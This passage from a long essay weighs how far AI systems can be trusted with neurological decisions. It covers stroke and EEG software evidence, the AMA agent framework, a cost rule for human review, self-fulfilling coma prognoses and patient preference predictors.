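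**Reversibility.** Epilepsy surgery removes the part of the brain where the seizures start. If the team chooses the wrong part, or the patient loses memory for words afterwards, a second operation cannot undo the harm. A system that can only postpone or withhold treatment can also cause permanent harm. If software wrongly clears a scan that shows a blocked artery, the patient goes untreated and brain tissue dies.

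**Time pressure.** Some patients in intensive care have long seizures without visible movement (electrographic status epilepticus). Only an EEG reveals them, and at night a hospital may have nobody on site who can read one. This urgency is a reason to let software act only on the step that can't wait, which is alerting the doctor on call. The decision to give a drug that may leave the patient on a ventilator can usually wait the few minutes the doctor needs to look at the recording.

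Whether a decision can be delegated depends partly on whether anyone can check the result. A specialist who threads a catheter towards a suspected clot soon sees whether the artery is blocked, so false alarms are caught. EEG readings are harder to check because experts disagree. Shahrizaila and Brinkmann point out that a model trained on one clinician's grading may not match another's standards.

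Treatment advice is even harder to check. *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management* (Shmilovitch, Katson et al., 2025) compared GPT-4's recommendations with experts' opinions and patients' outcomes. Neither is a perfect standard, since experts can be wrong and a patient can do badly after a good decision.

A study protocol, *Real-time prospective (shadow mode) validation of an AI-based clinical decision support system*, illustrates the limits of checking a system's predictions. A researcher at each of three stroke centres will enter patients' data into a system that predicts their disability at three months, and the treating doctors won't see the predictions. The system makes a separate prediction for thrombolysis, thrombectomy, both and neither. Each patient will receive only one of these, so the other three predictions can't be checked against an outcome.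 The study can therefore test whether the forecasts are accurate on average for the treatments patients received, but it can't show directly that following the system's preferred option would have been better.

**Fit between the tested and the treated population.** Shahrizaila and Brinkmann give the example of an EEG model that is trained on recordings from one manufacturer's amplifiers and may fail on another's, because the two sample the signal at different rates or filter it differently. Recordings from a well-funded academic centre may also differ greatly from those made in a rural hospital with old equipment and electrical interference. A hospital can't assume that a published accuracy figure applies to its own patients, and even a figure it has checked locally may no longer apply after it buys a new recorder.

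**Dependence on the patient's values.** Two people with the same scan, seizures and predicted risk from epilepsy surgery can reasonably make opposite choices, even if the forecast becomes more accurate. An interpreter who dreads losing words may refuse surgery, while a farmer who cannot work without driving may accept it. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a physician's opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, makes a similar point about treatment generally, that an automated diagnosis does not settle whether the treatment is affordable, tolerable or wanted. The AMA lists shared decision-making among the physician's enduring responsibilities. The hardest decisions of this kind concern life support for patients who can no longer say what they would want.

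These six features can't be added up into a score, because one of them, the patient's values, can rule out delegation by itself, even if the software is accurate and the decision can wait. The other five trade off against each other. For example, a seizure alarm with many false positives may still be worth having, because each one requires only a short walk to the bedside.

### The AMA's framework for AI agents

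On 13 October 2026, the AMA released a governance framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur, in the National Law Review, quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework is not binding. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, describes it as one of several attempts by industry groups to give guidance on agents in the absence of federal regulation.

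A hospital with no EEG specialist at night could use the framework's four questions to assess software that monitors intensive care patients for seizures.

The first question is what clinical function the AI performs. The hospital would specify the task, the intended use, the patients and the setting. "Pages the doctor on call about possible seizures in adults in intensive care" would be a usable answer. "EEG analysis" would be too vague, because it could cover anything up to diagnosing epilepsy in a child.

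The hospital would then ask what evidence shows the AI can perform this function, and what happens if it fails. According to Kallur, the AMA wants clinicians to examine performance, safety, clinical benefit, fit with the population and uncertainty, and to be stricter where failure would do more harm. A missed seizure could injure the brain, which is a greater harm than waking a doctor with a false page, so the hospital would examine missed seizures most closely. It would also have to count the false pages, because doctors start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

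Authority and oversight cover what the AI may do and under what conditions. In this example, it may page the doctor but not order a drug, and it may run only while somebody is available to answer. The last question is who is responsible for the risks and outcomes. The AMA would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A nurse who cannot change the alarm's threshold would bear little responsibility if someone else had set it badly.

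The AMA also recommends often revisiting the questions about evidence and authority. To do this, Liu and Liu suggest that a hospital write down what the software is permitted to do and under which operating conditions, link each permission to evidence from that setting, and withdraw or reduce the permission when a condition fails. If the hospital replaced its EEG recorders, it would withdraw the seizure alarm's permission to page anyone until staff had retested it.

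Doctors seem to share the AMA's emphasis on evidence. In the AMA's (2026) survey, 88% of physicians considered robust validation of safety and efficacy important for wider adoption. But the four questions have no thresholds, so the seizure alarm's manufacturer and a sceptical neurologist could both answer them honestly and still disagree about whether its authority was justified. None of them covers what the patient wants. Under the framework, providers define the oversight an agent needs, but a hospital also has to find out whether that oversight does more good than harm.

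### When human review is worth its cost

A clinician who examines an AI output before it takes effect can stop a mistake. She can also change a correct output into a wrong one, and the patient has to wait while she reads. Simple arithmetic shows when the benefit is larger than the cost. It needs five quantities:

- p is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong.
- r is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects.
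- f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.
- H is the harm of a wrong action.
- D is the harm that waiting for the review does to the average patient.

Without review, the average harm per output is p·H. With review, some errors remain, the reviewer adds a few of her own, and everyone waits, so the average harm is p·(1 − r)·H + (1 − p)·f·H + D. Review pays when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

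p·r·H > (1 − p)·f·H + D

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the harm that the review causes.

As an invented example, suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and gets 2% of them wrong. The reviewer catches half of these 200 errors, which prevents 100 wrong actions. If she also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs, she causes 98 wrong actions. Her review then prevents a net two wrong actions and is worthwhile only if D is below 0.0002H. If she wrongly changes only 0.2% of the correct outputs, she causes about 20 wrong actions and prevents a net 80, so review is worthwhile as long as D is below about 0.008H.

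In a memory clinic, waiting a few minutes does almost no harm, so either version of this reviewer would be useful. In acute stroke, brain tissue is dying, and the average harm of the wait could well exceed 0.008H. The hospital may still be able to keep the review, because it can sometimes reduce D by having a nurse draw up the drug while the physician checks the scan.

When the wait does no harm, H appears on both sides and cancels out, so severity alone doesn't justify review. If a mistake would be catastrophic, the reviewer's own mistakes may be too, and review is justified only if she prevents more of them than she causes. In practice her mistakes may be milder, for instance if she mostly errs towards ordering another test, and the rule would then need a separate, smaller H for them.

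Review also becomes less valuable as the system improves, so a reviewer who was clearly useful may add almost nothing after a software upgrade. If the system's error rate falls to 0.5% and the careful reviewer still catches half of the errors and spoils 0.2% of the correct outputs, she prevents 25 wrong actions in 10,000 and causes about 20.

Reviewing only the doubtful cases can therefore be better. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs are marked as uncertain and contain 155 of the 200 errors. A reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs would prevent about 78 wrong actions and cause about 8. She would prevent a net 69 wrong actions by reading a tenth of the outputs, compared with two by reading them all.

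This works only if the system accurately indicates when its output is uncertain. Shahrizaila and Brinkmann want every EEG report to include a confidence measure that falls when the recording is noisy or a pattern could be a harmless look-alike.

Most importantly, the rule omits the patient's values. It counts every output as right or wrong, but the interpreter and the farmer would disagree about which advice on surgery was wrong. It also uses averages. A system with a low overall error rate may make most of its errors in one group of patients, and a system used in a hundred hospitals may repeat the same mistake in all of them.

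The rule also leaves out the reviewer's time, which she could have spent on other patients. In its general guidance on AI agents, IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital technology and media, insists that people remain accountable but accepts that continuous oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. But reviewing also keeps clinicians in practice, and 88% of physicians in the AMA's survey were concerned about losing skills.

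A hospital rarely knows r and f, but it can estimate them by slipping cases with known answers into the reviewer's normal work. Without such a test, a policy that requires human review relies on guesses about both the reviewer and the software.

### What trials of stroke software tested

Detecting large-vessel occlusions on scans is probably neurology's best candidate for an alert delegated to software. Researchers have measured how accurate the software is on its own and how it affects both how well doctors read scans and how quickly patients are treated.

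*Using a Deep Learning-Based Decision Support System* tested the software alone and as an aid to clinicians. Of the 477 patients scanned, 112 had an occlusion (a blocked artery). Four clinicians read the scans together without help, then again at least two weeks later with the software's output. They had only plain CT, which shows occlusions much less clearly than CT angiography, a scan with dye in the arteries. The counts below were calculated from the reported percentages.

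| Reader | Occlusions found, of 112 | False alarms, of 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Four clinicians, by consensus | 85 (75.9%) | 62 (17.0%) |
| Software alone | 99 (88.4%) | 32 (8.8%) |
| Clinicians with the software | 103 (92.0%) | 27 (7.4%) |

The software alone did better than the clinicians alone. Adding the clinicians to the software reduced the total number of mistakes in 477 scans from 45 to 36, though the difference is small enough to be chance. If the difference is real, and a missed clot counts the same as a false alarm, the review rule justifies involving the clinicians as long as D, the average harm from waiting, is less than about 2% (9/477) of the harm of a mistake.

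The clinicians always read the scans without help first, so part of their improvement may have come from seeing them a second time. The study was also retrospective, and almost a quarter of its patients had an occlusion. If a hospital ran the software with the same accuracy on 1,000 patients of whom only 50 had an occlusion, it would find 44 of them and raise 84 false alarms. About a third of its alarms would be right, compared with three quarters in the study. Doctors could accept that if an alarm only moved a scan up the list, but not if it sent a patient for a procedure.

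*Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* tested 21 clinicians from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) on 20 cases, half of them with an occlusion. Each clinician used the Brainomix software for ten cases in one session and for the other ten in a later session, which makes familiarity a less likely explanation for any improvement. With the software, they detected occlusions more accurately, more quickly and with more confidence, but their diagnoses did not differ significantly. The study used only 20 cases and didn't test the software without a clinician.

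Better scan reading helps patients only if it changes their treatment. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* describes a trial that examined this in working hospitals. Groups of hospitals switched the software on in random order. Of the 243 patients, doctors treated 131 before the switch, 103 after it and 9 during the transition. The before and after groups were similar, except that scans from the after group showed slightly less early damage.

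This design gives much better evidence about speed than a simple year-to-year comparison. It cannot show whether the software could safely decide alone, since doctors still chose and performed each thrombectomy. A study of treatment times also cannot show how many patients went untreated because both the software and the doctors missed the clot.

Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-based decision support software*, studied the e-Stroke software at one NHS hospital that sends its thrombectomy patients elsewhere. They compared treatment and outcomes before and after the hospital began using it on 1 March 2020, and report no other significant changes at the time. However, Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown began later that month and affected who came to hospital and how quickly ambulances could move them, so the comparison can't separate the software's effect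 from the pandemic's. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with Brainomix, which makes e-Stroke.

GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a much larger trial of decision support for acute ischaemic stroke, randomised whole hospitals rather than individual patients to use the system or not. *Infarct volume versus NIHSS score for ischemic and bleeding risk stratification*, a later analysis, counted further strokes and bleeding over 90 days in 14,949 of the trial's patients. A trial of this size can detect modest effects on patients' health, which a test of scan reading can't do.

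The study tested a system that advised doctors, so even a clear benefit would not justify letting the system treat patients alone. The investigators also didn't systematically record bleeding into the damaged part of the brain, and the rate of that bleeding is the most important figure for deciding whether to delegate thrombolysis.

### What studies of EEG software tested

SCORE-AI classifies a whole routine EEG as normal or abnormal, then sorts any abnormality by whether it suggests epilepsy and whether it affects one area of the brain or much of it. Shahrizaila and Brinkmann report that its developers trained it on more than 30,000 EEGs labelled by 17 experts and validated it on three independent sets of recordings, where it was about as accurate as experts. The current commercial version, autoSCORE 2.0, is cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and carries the European CE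 mark.

This is good evidence that the software can read EEGs, at least on recordings like those in the test sets. It doesn't show that patients do as well when nobody else looks at the EEG. Shahrizaila and Brinkmann warn that software can mistake electrical interference or body movements for seizures. Someone wrongly labelled as having epilepsy can lose their driving licence and take unnecessary drugs for years, and the label may look well founded because it came from a test.

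The evidence for software that detects seizures in real time varies considerably. For Persyst, Shahrizaila and Brinkmann list a comparison of about 7,900 critical-care records in which the seizure detector was no worse than expert reviewers. Ceribell makes a simplified EEG that staff can set up at the bedside, and its software was the first the FDA cleared to diagnose electrographic status epilepticus. The study they list for it was retrospective and covered 353 patients from six hospitals. For Epitel's system, which marks possible seizures in recordings made at home, most of the evidence comes from the company.

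Empatica's wristband measures movement and skin signals, and already alerts a family member or carer to a convulsive seizure without a clinician's involvement. Investigators tested it prospectively in two groups of 135 to 141 patients in epilepsy units, comparing its detections with expert readings of video and EEG.

The wristband has a small amount of clinical authority because its alert takes effect without anyone's approval, and most of the six features support giving it that authority. The person it calls can check the result within seconds. A false alarm interrupts an evening. A missed seizure leaves the patient no worse off than without the band, unless the family has stopped checking because they trust it. The remaining weakness is population fit, because convulsions are easier to detect in a hospital bed than at home, where people make other rhythmic movements such as brushing their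 teeth or playing the drums.

Shahrizaila and Brinkmann list only one tool that was tested in a randomised comparison of doctors with and without AI. It uses cooperating language-model agents to interpret tests of nerves and muscles. The investigators assigned 200 patients to have their results interpreted by a physician alone or by a physician with the agents, and found no difference. Because a physician took part in both groups, the trial can't show how the agents would have done alone. The system has no regulatory clearance.

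The International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology, which represents specialists in these tests, has called for AI to supplement their expertise, not replace it. The evidence on routine EEGs fits that position. But the position may be too cautious for alarms that call someone to the bedside, if it means that an expert must confirm the seizure before anyone goes.

### Where systems have worked with less supervision

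Hindustan Times cites a 2026 study of an autonomous system called MIRA, which reached the right diagnosis in 87.8% of 311 cases built from simulated health records, compared with 78.1% for physicians. It also cites a trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failures. A correct diagnosis does not ensure recovery, so MIRA's result can't replace a trial that follows patients.

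The same article describes the closest existing model for delegating dose changes. In 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, which gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions on their insulin. A clinician sets the target and the limits, and the system can withhold its advice or tell the patient to seek help. An equivalent for epilepsy would need a measure as dependable as a glucose reading, and seizure diaries are less dependable than that. Delegating the renewal of unchanged prescriptions is a smaller step, and a pilot in Utah is testing it outside neurology.

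The case for delegating administrative work rests more on its low stakes than on trials. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) proposes that agents in kidney medicine write documentation, sort messages, coordinate referrals and escalate cases to clinicians, all within limits set in advance. It argues that a tool can increase a clinician's workload if she has to interpret each output and carry out every step herself. The paper reports no tests of such an agent, but the tasks are much the same in a neurology clinic.

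### Ten decisions

The table uses the six features and the available evidence to judge how far each of ten decisions can be delegated. "Acts" means the system may proceed without approval of each case, "proposes" means a clinician must approve each action, and "informs" means the system supplies information for a decision that people make themselves. The judgements are based on current evidence, and a hospital would still have to test the particular product on its own patients.

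| Decision | Authority the evidence supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Booking routine appointments | Acts; sends worrying symptoms to a named nurse | Staff can easily correct a wrong booking, and the nurse handles the dangerous exceptions |
| Summarising records before a visit | Informs; the clinician can open the originals | The clinician can check what the summary includes but may not notice what it omits |
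| Sorting patients' messages | Acts to move a message up the queue; may not close one | A person still reads every message, though those further down wait longer |
| Alerting the stroke team to a possible large-vessel occlusion | Acts; a radiologist still reads every scan | Minutes matter, detection is accurate in tests, and a person checks before treatment |
| Alerting staff to a possible seizure in intensive care | Acts; a doctor looks at the EEG before giving drugs | Delay can injure the brain, and a false alarm does little harm if false alarms are rare |
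| Reporting a routine EEG | Proposes; a trained reader signs the report | Accuracy matches experts in validation, but equipment differs and a false diagnosis can last for years |
| Adjusting a brain stimulator within set limits | Acts under a standing order | Trials have tested the devices in patients, and each adjustment is small and quick to reverse |
| Changing the dose of an epilepsy or Parkinson's drug within set limits | Proposes | Drugs take longer to reverse, the signals are unreliable, and there is usually time for approval |
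| Giving thrombolysis | Informs; the physician decides, with consent where possible | A haemorrhage can be fatal, the patient's view of the disability matters, and the trials tested support for doctors |
| Performing epilepsy surgery | Informs; the patient decides with the surgical team | The operation is irreversible, there is time to discuss it, and the right choice depends on what the patient values |

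## Decisions for patients who cannot speak for themselves

Many of the most serious decisions in neurology concern people who, unlike a patient considering epilepsy surgery, cannot say what they are afraid of losing or refuse a treatment that the software recommends.

### Capacity, surrogates and advance directives

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular medical decision at the time it arises. Doctors usually check whether the patient understands the facts, recognises that they apply to her, can weigh the options and can express a choice. A man with mild dementia may be able to decide about a flu jab but not about brain surgery.

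Some people write an advance directive while they still have capacity, setting out which treatments they would want later. Most people never write one, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a 2025 review, and a directive often fails to cover the situation that arises. The decision then usually falls to a surrogate, often a close relative. Under the standard of substituted judgement, the surrogate tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate looks for the option that best serves the patient's overall well-being.

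Neurological illness complicates these arrangements. Aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, can leave a patient able to reason but unable to communicate her choice, so staff may wrongly conclude that she lacks capacity. Delirium, a sudden confusion often caused by an infection or a drug, can leave a patient without capacity for only a few days. In dementia, the loss of capacity is slower and uneven.

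These patients also can't correct a machine. If a language model wrongly writes that a patient has stopped taking her blood thinner, she would normally notice the error when the doctor mentioned it. With aphasia, she may know that the note is wrong but be unable to say so, and her daughter may not know which pills she takes. The clinician must then review the note without help from the person most likely to spot the mistake.

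### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Many people whom doctors resuscitate after the heart stops remain in a coma because the brain went without oxygen. Doctors estimate the chance of recovery from eye reflexes, the EEG, a test of whether signals from a nerve in the arm reach the brain's surface, and a blood marker of nerve-cell damage. Guidelines advise waiting at least 72 hours. The doctors and the family then decide whether to continue life support. According to *Burying our mistakes* (2020), as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment.

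A forecast of a poor outcome can cause the death that seems to confirm it. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They imagine Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect severe disability at best, his family agrees to stop life support, and he dies. If the forecast was wrong, he died when he could have recovered, but his records would look the same either way. When doctors forecast a good outcome, treatment continues, and the mistake becomes clear if the patient doesn't wake. Doctors can therefore learn much more easily from forecasts that were too optimistic than from those that were too pessimistic.

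Mertens and colleagues don't conclude that the family was wrong. Keeping Hans alive only to check the forecast could leave him in a condition he would have hated.

Researchers have built many machine-learning models for cardiac arrest, including some that forecast neurological recovery. In *Application of Machine Learning for Patients With Cardiac Arrest*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) note that some models appear to outperform traditional scores, but that systematic evidence is lacking. That evidence is hard to gather because the records these models learn from contain many deaths like Hans's.

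Even if researchers hide a new model's forecasts from the treating doctors, the older tests those doctors still use can bias the model's evaluation. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false-positive rate of 7.7% for one of them, the nerve-signal test. If that test wrongly indicates a hopeless case and the doctors withdraw treatment, the researchers record a poor outcome. They then count the same mistaken forecast by a new model as correct, and a correct forecast of recovery as an error.

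*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves mathematically that a model's accuracy can even improve when the model starts to do harm. Suppose a hospital continues treatment for 200 comatose patients. A model gives 100 of them a favourable forecast and the other 100 an unfavourable one. In the first group 60 patients recover, and in the second 20 do.

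Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who recovered had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Here it is:

(60/80 × 80/120) + ½ × (60/80 × 40/120 + 20/80 × 80/120) = 0.71

The hospital now withdraws treatment from everyone with an unfavourable forecast. Among the next 200 similar patients, 60 recover in the favourable group and none in the other:

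(60/60 × 100/140) + ½ × (60/60 × 40/140) = 0.86

Twenty people who would have recovered have died, and the model looks better than before. The proof covers a simple case in which everyone previously received treatment and the model divides patients into two groups. If treatment helps both groups and the hospital then treats only the group with the better forecast, the AUC cannot fall, regardless of how good the model was at the start.

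Checking calibration would expose the problem in this example. If a model is well calibrated, then, for instance, 20% of the patients it gives a 20% chance of recovery do recover, and here none did. But if the model had been trained on data from a hospital that already withdrew treatment from such patients, it would have predicted almost no recoveries, and the deaths would have matched its predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed outcomes. In this case, doctors using the model would have continued the old practice, including any mistakes.

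Researchers have tried to keep these deaths from distorting their models. *Predicting neurological recovery with Canonical Autocorrelation Embeddings* (2019) trained a coma model only on patients who lived. This avoids copying doctors' premature withdrawals of life support, but a doctor doesn't yet know whether a new patient will survive, as everyone in the training data did. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, especially if an AI system learns from the results of its own advice.

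### How often the forecasts are wrong

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient whose treatment stopped, so researchers have to estimate it. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths at one US centre. Of these patients, 867 had died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 had died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. For each case, three or four experts independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

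At least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more in 63.8% of cases, and all of them did in 15.9%. At least one put it at 10% or more in 14.2% of cases, and all of them did in only 18 cases. The study concludes that experts thought most of these patients had recovery potential, but this is true only if a 1% chance in one expert's opinion counts as potential. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and they had learned to make prognoses from the same one-sided feedback. Their disagreement matters more, because a model trained on one expert's judgements could give a different forecast from a model trained on another's.

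Mass General Brigham's *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal* (2024) reports that some of these patients might have survived if treatment had continued. The investigators used data on 1,392 patients from 18 US trauma centres to model how likely withdrawal was for each patient, according to Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024). UPMC's *Timing of recovery after severe traumatic brain injury* (2026) describes a follow-up study that matched patients who died after withdrawal with similar patients. NR Times' *Early care withdrawal may limit recovery after severe TBI, study suggests* reports that nearly a quarter of survivors regained partial independence between six months and two years after the injury. But matching accounts only for what researchers recorded, and doctors may have seen signs of a worse injury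 that were not in the data.

There is also good evidence that careful forecasts are seldom wrong. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest and whose doctors didn't withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. By day 7, 15 patients had at least two unfavourable test results, and one of them had a good outcome a year later. That patient's unfavourable results had all disappeared by the second week. By day 14, 16 patients had at least two unfavourable results, and none of them had a good outcome. In studies from South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal is rare or did not occur, no patient with unfavourable results on a pair of tests had a good outcome.

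Sixteen patients is a small sample. Even if one in six such patients could recover, about one in twenty groups of that size would include no recoveries. The two-test rule also identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly. Clinicians would be most tempted to use an AI forecast for the rest, whose standard tests give no clear answer, but its errors would be hardest to detect in those same patients.

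The outcome labels in the data also reflect a judgement about which lives count as a good result. Goetze and colleagues classed patients who needed substantial daily help as having poor outcomes, and 25 of the 68 patients with poor outcomes were alive after a year. Elmer and colleagues counted anyone who left hospital conscious as having a good outcome, even if they depended on others, partly because many would improve further. A family shown a "90% chance of poor outcome" would need to know which definition was used to train the model.

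One safeguard is to separate the forecast from the advice. In the TEMP-CARE trial of fever treatment after cardiac arrest, an outside physician forecasts the patient's outcome but makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support (*Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, 2025). Hospitals could limit AI systems to forecasts in the same way, though a sufficiently poor forecast may have the same effect as a recommendation.

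### Awareness that nobody can see

Doctors can also misjudge the patient's current condition. In 2006, researchers asked a young woman in a vegetative state, awake but with no visible sign of awareness, to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, showed activity similar to that of healthy volunteers, according to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*. Neurologists call this cognitive motor dissociation, or covert awareness.

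Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for cognitive motor dissociation in 353 adults at six centres, using functional MRI, EEG or both. Of 241 patients with no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded on at least one test. *Can she hear me?* (2026) applies the 25% figure to patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness (the vegetative state), but some of the 241 showed other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Among those in a coma or vegetative state, the published percentages imply a rate of about one in five.

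The researchers also tested 112 patients who visibly followed commands, and the scans and EEGs detected a response in only 43 of them. A positive result is a strong reason to delay withdrawing treatment. But because the tests missed more than 60% of patients known to respond, a negative result can't show that a patient is unaware and is a poor reason to withdraw treatment.

The proportion of intensive care patients with covert awareness could be quite different. The median patient in the study was almost eight months past an injury that many others would not have survived, and rates ranged from 2% to 45% between centres. Even so, the result shows a problem with using bedside diagnoses as training labels. Software trained to reproduce them would learn to classify covertly aware patients as unconscious, and tests against the same diagnoses would count this as correct. Machine learning can also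 help to find these patients, and some of the centres used it to analyse the EEGs.

### Determining death by neurological criteria

A ventilator can keep the heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working, and in many countries doctors may then declare the person dead. US law refers to the entire brain, while British practice concentrates on the brainstem, which controls breathing and wakefulness. Doctors establish what caused the damage and rule out anything that could imitate a permanent loss of brain function, such as sedatives or low body temperature. They confirm that the patient is in a coma and has no brainstem reflexes. They then stop the ventilator's breaths while supplying oxygen, to see whether rising carbon dioxide makes the patient breathe.

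After a forecast of poor recovery, the family can choose whether to continue treatment, but after a determination of death they usually can't. The surrogate's authority over treatment ends, and clinicians stop the ventilator unless the patient's organs will be donated. The findings on covert awareness don't undermine a properly performed determination, because Bodien and colleagues studied patients in comas and related states, not people who met the criteria for death.

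AI could help the examiners by searching the record for a sedative given during the night, or for kidney failure that would make the drug stay in the body longer. It should not make the determination itself. Repeating an examination takes hours at most, so automation offers little benefit, and a false positive would be fatal. Researchers could compare the software with expert examiners, but any mistake that both made would stay hidden once the ventilator was turned off.

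The distinction also matters when researchers prepare training data. The TEMP-CARE protocol and Elmer and colleagues both separate death by neurological criteria from death after withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. If hospitals record them under the same heading, the training data won't distinguish an observed loss of brain function from a decision based on a forecast.

### Dementia and capacity that comes and goes

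In an invented case, a neurologist offers an antibody drug to a retired teacher with early Alzheimer's disease. In the morning the patient can explain that the drug might slow her decline and might make her brain bleed. That evening, tired and feverish, she thinks it is a vitamin. Capacity can fluctuate like this in dementia, especially dementia with Lewy bodies, and delirium makes it worse. The neurologist would normally treat the infection and ask again when the patient is at her best. The patient can wait a few weeks but not indefinitely, because these drugs work best early in the disease and not at all once it is advanced (Breithaupt, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence in ADRD*).

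They propose that language models talk to patients, collect their histories and help explain results under clinicians' supervision. Such a system could explain the drug to the teacher on several mornings and show the neurologist how consistent her answers were. But an agent that could also order the drug might ask her five times, get four refusals and act on the single yes. A person, preferably someone who knew her before she became ill, has to judge which answer reflects what she wants.

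A test score wouldn't settle the teacher's capacity either. Breithaupt and colleagues cite a study in which a tablet-based test detected every case of dementia and 84% of cases of milder impairment, compared with 75% and 25% for a common clinic test. These figures measure how well the tests detect disease. Many people with dementia can still make some decisions, and a memory test doesn't show whether she understands the risk of bleeding.

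A patient's past and present wishes sometimes conflict. Suppose a man wrote that he would refuse antibiotics if he developed dementia. He now has dementia and pneumonia, is content, does not remember writing this, and asks for help. Ethicists disagree about which wish should count. Software with a detailed record of his earlier opinions would only strengthen the case for following his earlier wish.

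### Predicting what the patient would have wanted

Surrogates are often wrong about what a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) describes an analysis of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, most of them involving life support, and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) cites a systematic review in which about a third of surrogates' predictions were wrong. Surrogates may also find the responsibility very distressing, as *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) notes.

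The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical remedy in 2014, the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, health and values, and about the treatments they would want in various scenarios. A model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would most likely choose. Rid and Wendler argued that the tool could predict an average person's preferences at least as accurately as surrogates do, but they were proposing it and had not tested it.

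Average accuracy would be a poor guide in any case. If 80% of people would refuse long-term ventilation in a coma, a program that always answered "refuse" would be right 80% of the time, more often than the typical surrogate, but it would be wrong about everyone who wanted to stay on the ventilator.

Critics object that population data do not reveal a patient's own reasons. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language model adapted to the individual, using material such as her earlier treatment decisions. This would bring the prediction closer to her values if she had left relevant evidence. But few people write about ventilators in their emails, and a language model can produce a confident answer from very little evidence.

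*Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024) lists further worries about autonomy, fairness, trust and reproducibility. It also notes that preference prediction in advertising can exceed 95% accuracy in some cases. Advertisers can check a prediction within seconds by seeing whether somebody clicked, but nobody can check whether an unconscious patient would have refused the ventilator. Researchers use hypothetical choices instead, and these may change once the illness is real.

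### Standing to act on a prediction

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question, what the patient would have chosen, and a moral claim, that others should follow that choice. A predictor can help only with the factual question. Predicting well doesn't give anyone standing, the recognised right to make a decision on another person's behalf. A patient's close friend might predict her choice better than her husband does, but that wouldn't entitle the friend to overrule him.

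Surrogates themselves make this distinction in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, which reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions. Twenty-one supported the idea of predictors. The other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests, so even a perfect prediction of preferences would not have settled their decision. Many thought surrogates should determine how the decision is made, whatever the patient's preferences. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups.

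Earlier research found that patients strongly supported predictors, and they might not want their surrogates to ignore the result. A patient could state in her advance directive how much weight the prediction should carry. Without such an instruction, a prediction is best treated as evidence, like an old letter in which she discussed her uncle's death. The surrogate can take it seriously and still explain why it doesn't fit.

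Letting an agent combine a recovery forecast with a preference prediction and then withdraw treatment would be especially risky, because either could be wrong and the patient's death would hide the mistake. If the forecast were right for 90% of patients and the preference prediction for 80%, and the errors were independent, both would be right for only 72%.

### What people with neurological conditions say

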